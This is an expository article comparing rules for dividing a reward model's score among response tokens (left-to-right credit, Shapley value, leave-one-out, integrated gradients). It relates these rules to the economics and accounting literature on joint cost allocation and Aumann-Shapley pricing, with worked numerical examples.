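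*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains that the axioms lead to the same equal split without using orders. If a score is 1 when all members of S are present and 0 otherwise, units outside S get nothing by the null-player axiom, members of S get equal credit by symmetry, and the credits sum to 1 by full allocation. Each member therefore gets 1/|S|. Any v is a weighted sum of such scores, with the interaction terms as weights, so linearity determines the credits in every other case. This proves that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

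Leave-one-out gives every member of S the whole term, so it counts a term with k members k times. In the film example, it counts the 6 points twice, which makes the total −1 − 3 + 12 = 8.

Subtracting the Shapley value from left-to-right credit gives the gap between them:

$$c_i - \phi_i = \sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ |S| \ge 2}} d(S) \left( \mathbf{1}[i \text{ is last in } S] - \frac{1}{|S|} \right),$$

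where the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Single-unit terms drop out, since both rules give them to the same unit. For a pair with a positive interaction, left-to-right credit moves half of the term from the earlier token to the later one. A negative interaction moves credit the other way.

Switching from left-to-right credit to the Shapley value can reverse the sign of a word's share. Suppose "not good" scores −2, "not" scores −1, "good" scores +3, and an empty reply scores 0. The interaction is then −2 + 1 − 3 = −4. Left-to-right credit assigns all of it to "good", so both words get −1. The Shapley value splits it equally, so "not" gets −3 and "good" gets +1. With the same four scores, "good" therefore counts as hurting the reply under the first rule and helping it under the second.

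The first token of a response is never last in a set of two or more tokens, so its left-to-right credit is its own score, with no share of its interactions with later tokens. The final token gets the full amount of every interaction it takes part in.

The choice of rule doesn't affect the credit of tokens that don't interact with others. Gevaert and Saeys give an example with three players who score 1, 2 and 4 alone. The first and second score 3 together, the first and third score 5, the second and third score 7, and all three score 8. Only the second and third players interact, which adds 1 to their joint score. Adding the players in numerical order gives credits of 1, 2 and 5. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, and the leave-one-out scores are 1, 3 and 5. All three methods give the first player 1.

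If every term of size two or more is zero, the score is a plain sum over tokens. The Shapley value and left-to-right credit then agree, and crediting the tokens in any other order gives the same result. With three or more tokens, the two rules can also agree because interactions cancel, so their agreement on one response doesn't prove that its tokens contribute to the score independently. Suppose three tokens score 0 separately, with an interaction of +2 between the first and second, −2 between the first and third, and +2 between the second and third. Both rules give 0, 2 and 0, even though all the value comes from interactions.

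A rule could also give each term to a single member without following any order, but it could then give a token negative credit even when adding that token never lowers the score. Suppose three tokens score 1 whenever at least two of them are present, so that each pair has an interaction of +1 and the set of three has −2. A rule might give the −2 to the first token and both of that token's pair terms to its partners, which would leave the first token with a credit of −2. Rules that follow an order, or average over several, can't produce this result. Kroupa and colleagues show that the rules that follow an order correspond exactly to consistent choices, in which a token that takes the term of a large set also takes the term of every smaller set inside it that contains the token.

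Interactions also depend on how we define v. Suppose the model being trained fills in missing words, as in Cao and colleagues' ideal definition, and suppose this is the earlier model, which always opens with "not" and usually continues with "bad". The expected reward is then 1.6 when both words are missing or only "not" is fixed, and 2 when only "bad" or both words are fixed.

If we subtract the starting value of 1.6 from each of these, "not" is worth 0, while "bad" and the full reply are each worth 0.4. The interaction is now 0.4 − 0 − 0.4 = 0, and the two rules agree that "not" gets 0 and "bad" gets 0.4, even though the response and the scorer haven't changed.

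Both sets of Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms can't settle which set is right. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the choice of v matters more than the choice of rule, because the axioms concern only how a rule combines the values of coalitions, and no rule can make up for a poor definition of those values. The paper considers full allocation the essential axiom when the aim is to explain a model's output, and the other axioms weak grounds for preferring the Shapley value.

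### When both tokens are necessary, and when either is enough

The interaction between two parts of a response can be positive or negative. If a checker gives a reward of 1 only when a response contains both an opening and a closing bracket, each bracket alone scores 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If a scorer gives 1 to any response that contains an apology, and a response contains two, each apology alone scores 1 and so do both together. The interaction is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

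The table gives the credits of the earlier and later token, in that order, when v is the score of the bare text.

| Rule | "not bad" (reward 2) | Both necessary (reward 1) | Either is enough (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right credit | −1, +3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | +2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | +5, +3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left-to-right credit gives the whole reward to the closing bracket in the first example, because it completes the pair, and to the first apology in the second, because it makes the other apology redundant. In both examples the two tokens contribute equally to every coalition, so by symmetry the Shapley value gives each of them half. Leave-one-out gives each bracket the full reward, for a total of twice what is available, because removing either bracket loses the whole reward. It gives the apologies nothing, because removing either one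 leaves the reward unchanged.

The gap between left-to-right division and the Shapley value grows with the number of tokens, n. Left-to-right division gives the whole reward to the last token if all n are necessary, and to the first if any one is enough. The Shapley value gives each token 1/n of the reward in both cases.

These left-to-right figures depend on scoring the bare prefix. Both tokens were also necessary in the two-token example that compared continuation values, but there the first token got +0.45 when the model usually got the second one right.

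The Shapley value gives half a point to each token whether the two are the brackets, the apologies, or unrelated tokens worth half a point each. Left-to-right credit separates the brackets from the apologies, but it gives the apologies 1 and 0, the same credits as when the first token earns the whole reward and the second does nothing. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe every such rule as summarizing the values of 2ⁿ coalitions in n numbers, so some loss is unavoidable. For two tokens, reporting the interaction term next to the credits would separate all these cases, since it is +1 for the brackets, −1 for the apologies and 0 for the others. A response of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairwise interaction terms, plus those for larger sets.

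## What did accountants and economists establish about dividing joint costs?

Dividing a reward among tokens has the same mathematical form as dividing a joint cost among the people who incurred it, a problem accountants and economists have studied for much longer. They write c(S) for the cost of serving only the users in S, where the earlier sections use v(S). They also disagree about order, again because the cost a user adds depends on who is already being served.

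*Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) collects much of this work. In one chapter, Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg distinguish joint costs from common costs. A joint cost arises when one process makes several products. For example, a packing house that buys a steer gets both beef and a hide, and no part of the steer's price belongs to the hide alone. A common cost arises when several users share one service, such as a computer department that works for two divisions of a firm.

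Firms routinely allocate such costs. Biddle and Steinberg cite a 1968 survey by Mautz and Skousen in which 306 of 346 firms charged common costs to their divisions. Among the firms that also supplied financial data, these costs averaged 7.83% of sales, while earnings averaged 6.29%. Mautz and Skousen then studied six diversified firms in detail and found that changing the allocation method could change which divisions looked most profitable.

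### Charging each user the cost it adds

The incremental method ranks the users and charges each one the amount it adds to the cost of serving those ranked before it. Left-to-right credit is the same calculation, with tokens as the users and their order in the text as the ranking.

In Young's example, a lecturer from Washington visits New York, Boston and Chicago on one trip, for a total fare of $540. Separate return trips would cost $120, $180 and $420. A trip to New York and Boston would cost $180, one to New York and Chicago $480, and one to Boston and Chicago $510. The table gives the charges to the three sponsors under three of the six possible rankings, and the average over all six.

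| Ranking | New York | Boston | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Boston, Chicago | $120 | $60 | $360 |
| Boston, New York, Chicago | $0 | $180 | $360 |
| Chicago, Boston, New York | $30 | $90 | $420 |
| Average of all six rankings | $60 | $105 | $375 |

Every row sums to $540, and nothing in the fares favors one ranking over another. No sponsor wants to come first, because the first one pays for a full return trip. If the sponsors ranked themselves by when they committed to the visit, each would gain by waiting for another to commit. In other cases, coming first is better. Young notes that the cost of storing each extra unit of water behind a dam falls up to a critical height and rises above it, so beyond that height the early users pay less.

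In *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, Tijs and Driessen (1986) formalize the complaint by saying that a method with a fixed ranking is not anonymous, because a user's charge depends on the user's place in the ranking as well as on the costs. The last row of the table gives the Shapley value, which is the average over all rankings.

The average still depends on what counts as a user. Young supposes that the lecturer gives two talks in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, at the same fares, and asks whether to charge by sponsor, by lecture or by minute. If each lecture is a separate player, the Shapley charges are $52 for New York, $123 for Boston and $365 for Chicago. Keeping each city's lectures together in the ranking gives the same totals as before.

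### Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions

In 1962 the economist Martin Shubik proposed that firms use the Shapley value in their internal accounts. *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (Shubik, 1984) recalls that the proposal reinterpreted Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions. He wanted internal prices and cost assignments that would give managers good incentives in a firm that leaves decisions to its divisions. The divisions are the players, and the value of a group is the profit it could make if the other divisions closed down.

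Biddle and Steinberg list the conventions. Full allocation means the books balance, and symmetry means divisions that differ only in name get the same share. The null-player axiom carries over unchanged. Additivity, which is part of linearity, lets an accountant allocate maintenance and marketing separately and add the results. Another convention, left implicit in the usual list of axioms, is that a division's share depends only on the profits that combinations of divisions could earn. Shubik also showed that each division gets at least what it could earn by itself and never loses by an action that raises the whole firm's profit.

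The proposal requires a lot of information. Ten divisions have 1,024 combinations, and a firm's records cover only the few it has operated. The managers who would have to estimate the rest have a stake in the answer. Shubik himself doubts that any accounting scheme can serve every purpose, since an accountant wants all costs allocated so that the books balance, while an economist wants an allocation that doesn't distort decisions about output.

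The Shapley value is easy to calculate in some problems. For example, the cost of a runway depends mainly on the largest aircraft that uses it. All landings share equally in the cost of a runway for the smallest type of aircraft, all landings except those of the smallest type share equally in the extra cost of serving the next type, and so on. With Young's data for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, a Boeing 707 would pay about 33 times as much per landing as a Fokker Friendship.

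### Prices for goods that come in quantities

Many costs depend on how much each user takes, as in a telephone system, which carries a very large number of small calls. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect on its own. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) used it to set internal telephone rates at Cornell University. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) describe this as the first use of prices based on the theory and apply the same method to the cost of shipping cargo to several destinations.

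Let C(q) be the cost of producing the quantities q = (q₁, …, q_n), with C(0) = 0. The Aumann-Shapley price of good i is

$$p_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\, dt.$$

The price p_i of good i is its average marginal cost as production of all goods grows in constant proportion from zero to the actual quantities. At a fraction t of full production, the marginal cost is the added cost per unit of making slightly more of good i, and the price averages this over t from 0 to 1. The good's total charge is q_i p_i. The charges sum to C(q) because, at each t, the growth in total cost is the sum of the growth due to each good.

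If the cost function is C = q₁²q₂, producing the quantities (2, 1) costs 4. Along the path (2t, t), with t running from 0 to 1, the marginal cost is 2(2t)(t) = 4t² for good 1 and (2t)² = 4t² for good 2. Both average 4/3, so good 1's share of the cost is 2 × 4/3 = 8/3 and good 2's is 4/3.

| Method | Good 1 pays | Good 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental, good 1 first | 0 | 4 |
| Incremental, good 2 first | 4 | 0 |
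| Shapley value over the two goods | 2 | 2 |
| Aumann-Shapley prices | 8/3 | 4/3 |

Neither good costs anything by itself, so the whole cost is an interaction term of 4, which accounts for the first three rows.

The Shapley value treats each good as all or nothing. Suppose we divide good 1 into equal lots and count each lot as a player. Good 2's Shapley charge falls from 2 to 5/3 with two lots, to 1.4 with ten, and towards 4/3 as the lots shrink. The Aumann-Shapley price doesn't change, because it treats the goods as infinitely divisible.

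In a chapter of Young's volume, Leonard Mirman, Yair Tauman and Israel Zang use a factory to show how much this can matter. The factory makes 40 units of product A and 200 of product B. It has one fast, cheap machine and two slow, expensive ones. Using the fast machine for B saves more money per minute than using it for A, so the cheapest plan makes all of B there and A on the slow machines, for a total of $1,000.

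An accountant who copies the prices from this plan charges $10 a unit for A and $3 for B. Yet A would cost only $1 a unit if B weren't occupying the fast machine. The Shapley value over the two products gives $5.50 for A and $3.90 for B. Aumann-Shapley prices are $1.82 for A and $4.64 for B, because the fast machine has room for both products until output reaches 10/11 of its actual level. Mirman and colleagues prefer the Aumann-Shapley prices because, they argue, the Shapley value leaves out the cost of intermediate quantities. Aumann-Shapley prices also leave out some of these costs, since they use marginal costs only at quantities where the goods are in their final proportions.

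### Five axioms and what each one excludes

In *A Unique Procedure for Allocating Common Costs from a Production Process*, Billera, Heath and Verrecchia (1981) introduced the method to accountants in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. Mirman and colleagues refer readers to that article for a detailed account of the axioms in accounting terms. The mathematical results followed a year later in two independent papers. In *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath (1982) prove that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. In *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, Mirman and Tauman (1982) derive the same prices without game theory, using axioms about only costs and quantities.

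Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016), in *Applied Cost Allocation*, restate Mirman and Tauman's axioms in symbols. With the requirement that prices cover the cost, there are five:

- Cost sharing: Σ q_i p_i(C, q) = C(q).
- Rescaling: if G(q) = C(λ₁q₁, …, λ_nq_n), then p_i(G, q) = λ_i p_i(C, (λ₁q₁, …, λ_nq_n)).
- Consistency: if C(q) = G(q₁ + … + q_n), then every good has the same price, p(G, q₁ + … + q_n).
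- Additivity: if C = G + H, then p(C, q) = p(G, q) + p(H, q).
- Positivity: if C never falls as quantities rise towards q, no price is negative.

Aumann-Shapley prices are the only ones that satisfy all five for every cost function with continuous first derivatives and no fixed cost.

Marginal-cost prices satisfy every axiom except cost sharing. In the example, both marginal costs at the final quantities are 4, so these prices would collect 2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 12 to cover a cost of 4. Scaling all marginal costs by the same factor to match the total cost restores cost sharing but breaks additivity. Suppose the cost is q₁ + q₂² and the firm makes one unit of each good. The marginal costs are 1 and 2, which scale to 2/3 and 4/3. If the accountant scales the two parts of the cost separately, each good gets a price of 1.

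Rescaling rules out charging the same amount for every unit. If a firm switches from kilograms to tonnes for one product, that product has a thousandth as many units, so its share of the total cost would shrink only because the unit of measurement changed.

Positivity rules out negative prices, which would be subsidies. Biddle and Steinberg show a similar problem in a method by Shane Moriarity. The method divides the savings from a shared service in proportion to what each division would pay without the service. In their example, one division's share of a $500 common cost is −$50, so the other two divisions pay part of that division's own processing costs.

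The consistency axiom excludes a fixed ranking. Mirman and colleagues explain the axiom with red and blue cars that cost the same to make. Suppose the cost of a batch is the cube of the number of cars, so that two red cars and one blue car cost 27. Consistency requires a price of 9 for each car. If the red cars come first, the incremental method charges 4 for each red car and 19 for the blue one. The Shapley value over the two colours also violates the axiom, because it charges 8.50 for each red car and 10 for the blue one. Both methods satisfy the other four axioms.

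To see how the axioms determine the prices for q₁²q₂, we can use the identity

$$6q_1^2q_2 + 2(q_1+q_2)^3 + 6q_1^3 = (2q_1+q_2)^3 + q_2^3.$$

By additivity, good 1's total price must be the same on both sides. In the term (2q₁ + q₂)³, a unit of good 1 counts as two units of a common good. The quantities (2, 1) make 5 common units, which cost 125, or 25 each, so good 1 has a price of 50. The same reasoning gives good 1 a price of 9 under (q₁ + q₂)³ and 4 under q₁³. The axioms give it a price of 0 under q₂³, since it doesn't affect that cost. The equation for good 1 is therefore 6p₁ + 18 + 24 = 50, so p₁ = 4/3. For good 2 it is 6p₂ + 18 = 25 + 1, so p₂ = 4/3 as well. Similar identities cover every polynomial, and positivity extends the result to other smooth costs.

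Fixed costs make the axioms contradict each other. Let the cost be F + q₁ + q₂, with one unit of each good. By consistency, each good's charge is 1 + F/2. But if an accountant splits the cost into q₁ and F + q₂, the charges under additivity would seem to be 1 for good 1 and 1 + F for good 2. Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983) therefore weakened additivity. Their version requires only that the charges add up under some division of the fixed cost among the parts of the variable cost, where a larger part never gets a smaller share. The only rule that satisfies the revised axioms divides the fixed cost in proportion to the Aumann-Shapley charges for the variable cost.

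### Rewarding efficiency

Additivity simplifies bookkeeping, but it's a weak reason to call a division fair. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, instead requires that a product's price not rise when its manager reduces its marginal cost at every level of output. Formally, if ∂F/∂q_i ≥ ∂G/∂q_i at all quantities, then good i's price under F must be at least its price under G. For divisible goods, Young proves that only Aumann-Shapley prices satisfy both this monotonicity condition and a symmetry condition. In the corresponding theorem for all-or-nothing users, the Shapley value is the only solution.

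One of the well-known methods that fail this test is "separable costs remaining benefits", which engineers often use when they plan dams. It charges each purpose the cost of adding it last, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to how much each purpose would still save compared with a project built for it alone. Young applies the method to a modified version of data from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that built dams for navigation, flood control and power. When the total cost rises by $3 million and all other costs stay the same, the charge for power falls by $169,000.

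The nucleolus, a rule that makes the worst-off group of users as well off as possible, has a similar defect, since it can lower a group's bill when the total cost rises. In a Swedish water project with a cost overrun of 4 million crowns, it lowers one group's bill by 490,000 crowns.

The incremental method satisfies monotonicity when the ranking is fixed, because each user always pays the cost it adds to the same set of predecessors. Young's theorem therefore excludes the method only through the symmetry condition, just as Mirman and Tauman's theorem excludes it only through consistency. Neither theorem is a reason to reject a ranking if we have already decided not to treat the users symmetrically.

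### Is every full allocation arbitrary?

The accounting researcher Arthur Thomas argued in works from 1969 onwards that cost allocations are arbitrary and impossible to defend. In Biddle and Steinberg's summary of the argument, no single method suits every decision, so the choice of one method for general use has to be arbitrary. Thomas also pointed out that production can grow from zero to its final level along many paths, and that each path gives a different attribution. In the example with q₁²q₂, growing good 1 to its full quantity before good 2 gives charges of (0, 4), the opposite order gives (4, 0), and growing both together gives (8/3, 4/3).

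Mirman and colleagues reply that the axioms select the path on which both goods grow together. This is correct, but it moves the disagreement to the axioms. The consistency axiom seems harmless for beef and hides because it concerns identical goods, which they are not. It affects their prices only because the axioms must hold for all cost functions at once, as in the identity above, where prices for interchangeable goods determined the prices for q₁²q₂. Anyone who thinks the hide should be charged only what it adds to the cost of the beef has reason to reject the axiom. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* also derives a family of weighted Aumann-Shapley prices alongside the symmetric ones.

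Biddle and Steinberg themselves reply that choosing a method isn't arbitrary just because no method suits every decision. Published accounts may need a single method, but managers can use different ones for different decisions.

The economist George Stigler raised a separate objection, that it's irrational to let an allocation of common costs affect how much a firm produces. The firm should instead compare a product's price with its marginal cost. Mirman and colleagues agree about output decisions, and they illustrate the difference between marginal values and allocations with a firm that has 101 units of each of two inputs. One more unit of the first input would add $100 to profit, and one more of the second would add $10. But the second input added $150 a unit until the firm reached its sales limit for one product, so its Aumann-Shapley value is $148.61 a unit, compared with $100 for the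 first. The firm can use the marginal figures to decide what to buy next and the Aumann-Shapley figures to divide the profit it has already made.

The argument that allocating costs improves incentives has had mixed success. Zimmerman (1979) suggested that overhead charges work like a tax that leaves managers with less to spend on perks, and that a fixed charge for a shared telephone line can approximate the cost of the delays callers impose on one another. Biddle and Steinberg object that such a tax need not be related to any actual cost. In another chapter of the volume, Theodore Groves proves that, for services all divisions share, no method can simultaneously allocate the full cost exactly, induce divisions to report their true demand, and produce the efficient level of service.

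Regulators have a more practical reason to allocate costs. A public utility usually has to cover its costs from its prices, and Young notes that marginal-cost prices do this only in special cases. The utility therefore needs some rule for allocating the remaining costs, whether or not a unique rule exists. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Cost-Axiomatic Pricing* describes how axioms can narrow the range of allocations without settling on one, by setting upper and lower limits on each service's share of the overhead.

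Under the stand-alone test, a common limit on charges, no group of users pays more than it would cost to serve that group separately. If the charges exactly cover the total cost, this also means that no group pays less than it adds to the cost of serving everyone else. In the lecture example, New York must pay between $30 and $120. The Shapley charges pass the test, but the ranking that starts with Boston fails because it charges New York nothing.

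The Shapley value doesn't always pass the stand-alone test. In Young's modified dam data, it assigns navigation and power a combined $380.1 million, although a dam for those two purposes alone would cost $378.8 million. Young also proves that with five or more users, no method can both pass the test whenever passing is possible and guarantee that a rise in one group's cost never lowers a member's charge. Young therefore recommends the Shapley value for costs that a firm reallocates regularly, and the nucleolus for one-off investments and for utilities that could lose customers to a competitor.

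Firms and regulators have used little of this theory. Biddle and Steinberg (1984), in *Allocations of joint and common costs*, conclude that it had only a limited effect on practice, partly because the proposals often overlooked why people wanted allocations. The 18 municipalities in the Swedish water project could form 262,143 possible groups, so the researchers merged them into six units to reduce the number. IIASA, the research institute behind the study, still warned that users may lack the information and technical knowledge that such methods need. Three decades later, Bogetoft and colleagues describe Aumann-Shapley pricing as the method economists almost unanimously recommend, but they find few applications. They demonstrate it with data that the Danish regulator had used to compare water companies.

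### Attribution walks in finance

Banks face the same problem when a forecast changes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) considers the forecasts of credit losses that US banks prepare for the Federal Reserve's stress tests and for their financial statements. Between two runs, the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models and the managers' adjustments can all change. Analysts often explain the difference with a "walk", in which they replace the old inputs one at a time, as in the earlier example of a retailer's inventory, and attribute each change in the forecast to the input just replaced.

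The way a change is divided among its causes can depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose an analyst forecasts expected losses by multiplying the loan balance by the loss rate. The balance rises from $100 million to $200 million and the rate from 2% to 3%, so expected losses rise from $2 million to $6 million. If the analyst updates the balance first, each input accounts for $2 million of the increase. If the analyst updates the rate first, the rate accounts for $1 million and the balance for $3 million. In either order, the contributions add up to the full $4 million increase.

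Mei and Lin treat the order of a walk as arbitrary and examine ways to remove its influence. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all the walks, but for ten inputs it needs up to 1,022 extra runs, compared with 9 for one walk. Sampling some of the orders takes fewer runs, and the contributions in each sampled walk still add up to the full change. In the invented example, the average over all walks assigns $2.5 million to the balance and $1.5 million to the rate.

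Another option, the Aumann-Shapley allocation, is to move all the inputs from their old values to their new ones at the same pace and add up each input's effect along the way. This works for a balance or an interest rate. But two runs can also contain different loans or use different versions of a model's code, and there may be no meaningful halfway point between two sets of loans or two versions of code.

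The Shapley value has a related problem, because it requires every mixture of old and new inputs to make sense. A new model may not run on last year's data format, for example. Mei and Lin recommend merging inputs that can't change separately into one player, or arranging them in groups, which leads to the Owen value. They advise banks to settle on the groups before looking at the results.

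## What do the Aumann-Shapley axioms imply for tokens?

Aumann-Shapley prices average a good's marginal cost while all quantities grow in proportion from zero. A factory can increase its output gradually, but a response either contains a token or doesn't. To apply the formula to text, we need something about each token that can grow gradually. One option is the probability that we keep the token, which gives the Shapley value. Another is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. Using the embedding gives a method called integrated gradients, which assigns different credits from the Shapley value.

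### Rules as paths

Suppose we keep each token i of a finished response with probability z_i, independently of the other tokens, and blank out the rest. An interaction term d(S) counts only when every member of S remains, so the expected score is

$$f(z) = \sum_S d(S) \prod_{i \in S} z_i.$$

The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this function in 1972. For "not bad" it is

$$f(z_1, z_2) = -z_1 - 3z_2 + 6z_1z_2.$$

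With both probabilities at 0.5, the expected score is −0.5, the average of the four scores 0, −1, −3 and 2.

A path from the empty response to the full one is any gradual way of raising the probabilities from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the path, the expected score changes at the rate −1 + 6z₂ as z₁ increases and at the rate −3 + 6z₁ as z₂ increases. A token's credit is the total change in the score due to increases in its own probability. The credits sum to the reward on every path, because the expected score always starts at 0 and ends at 2.

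Left-to-right credit raises one probability at a time. Raising z₁ while z₂ is 0 changes the score by −1, and raising z₂ afterwards changes it by +3. The Aumann-Shapley path is the diagonal, where both probabilities equal t:

$$\int_0^1 (-1 + 6t)\,dt = 2, \qquad \int_0^1 (-3 + 6t)\,dt = 0.$$

These are the Shapley values of "not" and "bad".

Other paths can give different credits. For example, the path z₁ = t, z₂ = t² gives each word +1. We can interpret such a path by giving each token a random arrival time between 0 and 1, with z_i as the probability that token i has arrived by time t. The two words are equally likely to come first on the diagonal, but "not" comes first two times in three on the curved path. The credits on the curved path are therefore two thirds of (−1, +3) plus one third of (+5, −3), which is (+1, +1).

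Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove the general result in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. If a function is multilinear, meaning no term raises a variable to a power above one, every path of this kind gives the same credits as some weighted average over orders. Economists call such an average a random-order value.

### Which axioms still have force

Full allocation, additivity, positivity and the null-player axiom all make sense for tokens unchanged, but they don't single out the diagonal. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) studies goods that come in whole units. When each user wants exactly one unit, just as each token appears once, and costs never fall as users join, the rules that satisfy these axioms are the random-order values, which include left-to-right credit.

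Moulin and Vohra also describe a rival principle, under which equal demands carry equal charges even when their costs differ, as when rural and urban letters need the same stamp. Giving every token an equal share of the reward would follow that principle. It satisfies full allocation and additivity, but it gives reward to tokens that contribute nothing.

The rescaling axiom adds no constraint here, because a probability has no unit of measurement. The consistency axiom doesn't help choose between orders. It applies when the cost depends only on the total quantity, as with red and blue cars. The product z₁z₂ doesn't depend only on z₁ + z₂, since it is 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 at (1, 0), where the total is 1 in both cases. The only multilinear functions of a total are straight lines, and for those every order gives the same credits.

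In the cost literature, the axiom reaches products through identities such as

$$2z_1z_2 = (z_1+z_2)^2 - z_1^2 - z_2^2.$$

Consistency and additivity then assign half of z₁z₂ to each good when both quantities are 1. But z₁² is not the expected score of any response when we keep tokens independently. Someone who only wants to divide such expected scores doesn't need a rule for z₁² and can reject the argument.

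Symmetry is again the only axiom left for choosing between the orders. Sun and Sundararajan see no reason in advance to treat variables differently, but their variables are quantities such as clicks and prices, which, unlike tokens, are not written in an order.

### From words to embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it calculates anything else. Unlike a word, an embedding can change gradually. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which moves all the embeddings together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. The credit of token i is

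$$c_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} R\big(b + t(e - b)\big)\, dt.$$

Here e_i is the token's embedding, b_i is its baseline, and R is the reward as a function of all the embeddings. The gradient shows how R responds to a small change in each coordinate, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This is the Aumann-Shapley formula with embedding coordinates in place of goods. The credits sum to R(e) − R(b).

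Using only the gradient at the finished text takes less computation, but it can miss a token's effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Averaging the gradient along the line from 0 to 2 and multiplying by 2 gives the full 1. In their tests, 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact total, though a translation system took up to 1,000.

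They also applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most credits matched the rules people already used, such as "how many" for a number, but others revealed faults, such as the network treating the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The method can therefore help with debugging, but these results don't test whether the size of each credit is right.

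With embeddings, the credits depend on more than the scores of texts. Let z_i now measure how far token i has moved from its baseline to its embedding. Suppose a fully present or fully absent word scores as it does in the film example. These four scores don't determine the reward in between, which might be

$$-z_1 - 3z_2 + 6z_1^2z_2.$$

Integrating along the straight line then gives 3 to "not" and −1 to "bad", instead of 2 and 0. So two reward models could score all four texts the same and still have different integrated gradients. Left-to-right credit and the Shapley value would be the same for both models, since they depend only on the four scores.

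Sun and Sundararajan prove that integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, and the Shapley value, which averages equally over orders, agree for all pairs of start and end points only if the function is multilinear, apart from terms that each involve a single variable. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of disagreement in which the function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the full output of 1 to the first input, which is the smaller one along the line. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

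In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) compare two ways of dividing the product x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives it half, which they consider naive. This is a good argument for integrated gradients if the exponent means something, as it might for a physical quantity. In a reward model, however, such an exponent describes how the network responds to inputs that lie between words and correspond to no text.

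### What rescaling means for an embedding

The rescaling axiom does constrain how credit is assigned to embeddings. If we multiply one coordinate of every embedding by ten and divide the weights that act on it by ten, every text keeps its score, so the axiom requires the credit to stay the same too. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because the coordinate's distance from the baseline grows tenfold while its gradient shrinks to a tenth. A token's total credit stays the same even if the change mixes the coordinates of its embedding, provided straight lines remain straight.

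Aumann-Shapley credit can change under other changes of scale. Replacing z₁ with z₁² throughout −z₁ − 3z₂ + 6z₁z₂ leaves the scores of all four texts unchanged, but the credit of "bad" falls from 0 to −1. Sun and Sundararajan report that the equal average over orders doesn't change under any order-preserving change of scale. This matters because an embedding's scale has no natural meaning. Unlike half a tonne of steel, which is still steel, half the embedding of "bad" usually isn't the embedding of any word.

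We must also choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and contains no information. A score near zero means little for a reward model, because its zero point is arbitrary. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, though they acknowledge that all-zero embeddings are not a valid input. They justify using them by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

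An input that equals its baseline gets no credit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that with a black baseline, the black pixels in an image of a blackbird get no credit for the bird being recognized. In the same way, if the baseline were made of full stops, no full stop in the response would get credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize the Shapley value because it mixes inputs with baselines in combinations that may be very different from the training data. The same criticism applies to their own method. With a zero baseline, the midpoint of the line halves every embedding, so the network's input there generally corresponds to no text. Left-to-right credit needs only the scores of prefixes, which are at least real text.

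### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with two uniqueness claims, and later work found gaps in both. The first was that only path methods satisfy full allocation, linearity and the null-player axiom, if credits may depend only on the function a network computes. This claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises and cost shares are never negative. Networks need not meet these assumptions, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false for them.

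Without those assumptions, a path can double back. Suppose the two brackets earn a reward of 1 only together, and we add the first and then the second, remove them in the same order, and add them again. The first bracket loses 1 point when we remove it, and the second gains 1 point each time we add it, so the credits are −1 and +2. These credits sum to 1, and the procedure is linear and gives null players no credit, but the first bracket gets negative credit even though its presence never lowers the score. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the claim by adding a positivity axiom, which requires averages over paths that never double back.

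The second claim was that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that this requirement applies only when two inputs have the same baseline and final value, so a path can bend in all other cases. Adding the rescaling axiom rules out those bent paths. They also prove three characterizations that don't start from single paths. One uses proportionality, the consistency axiom from cost sharing, which they concede seems more sensible for costs than for networks.

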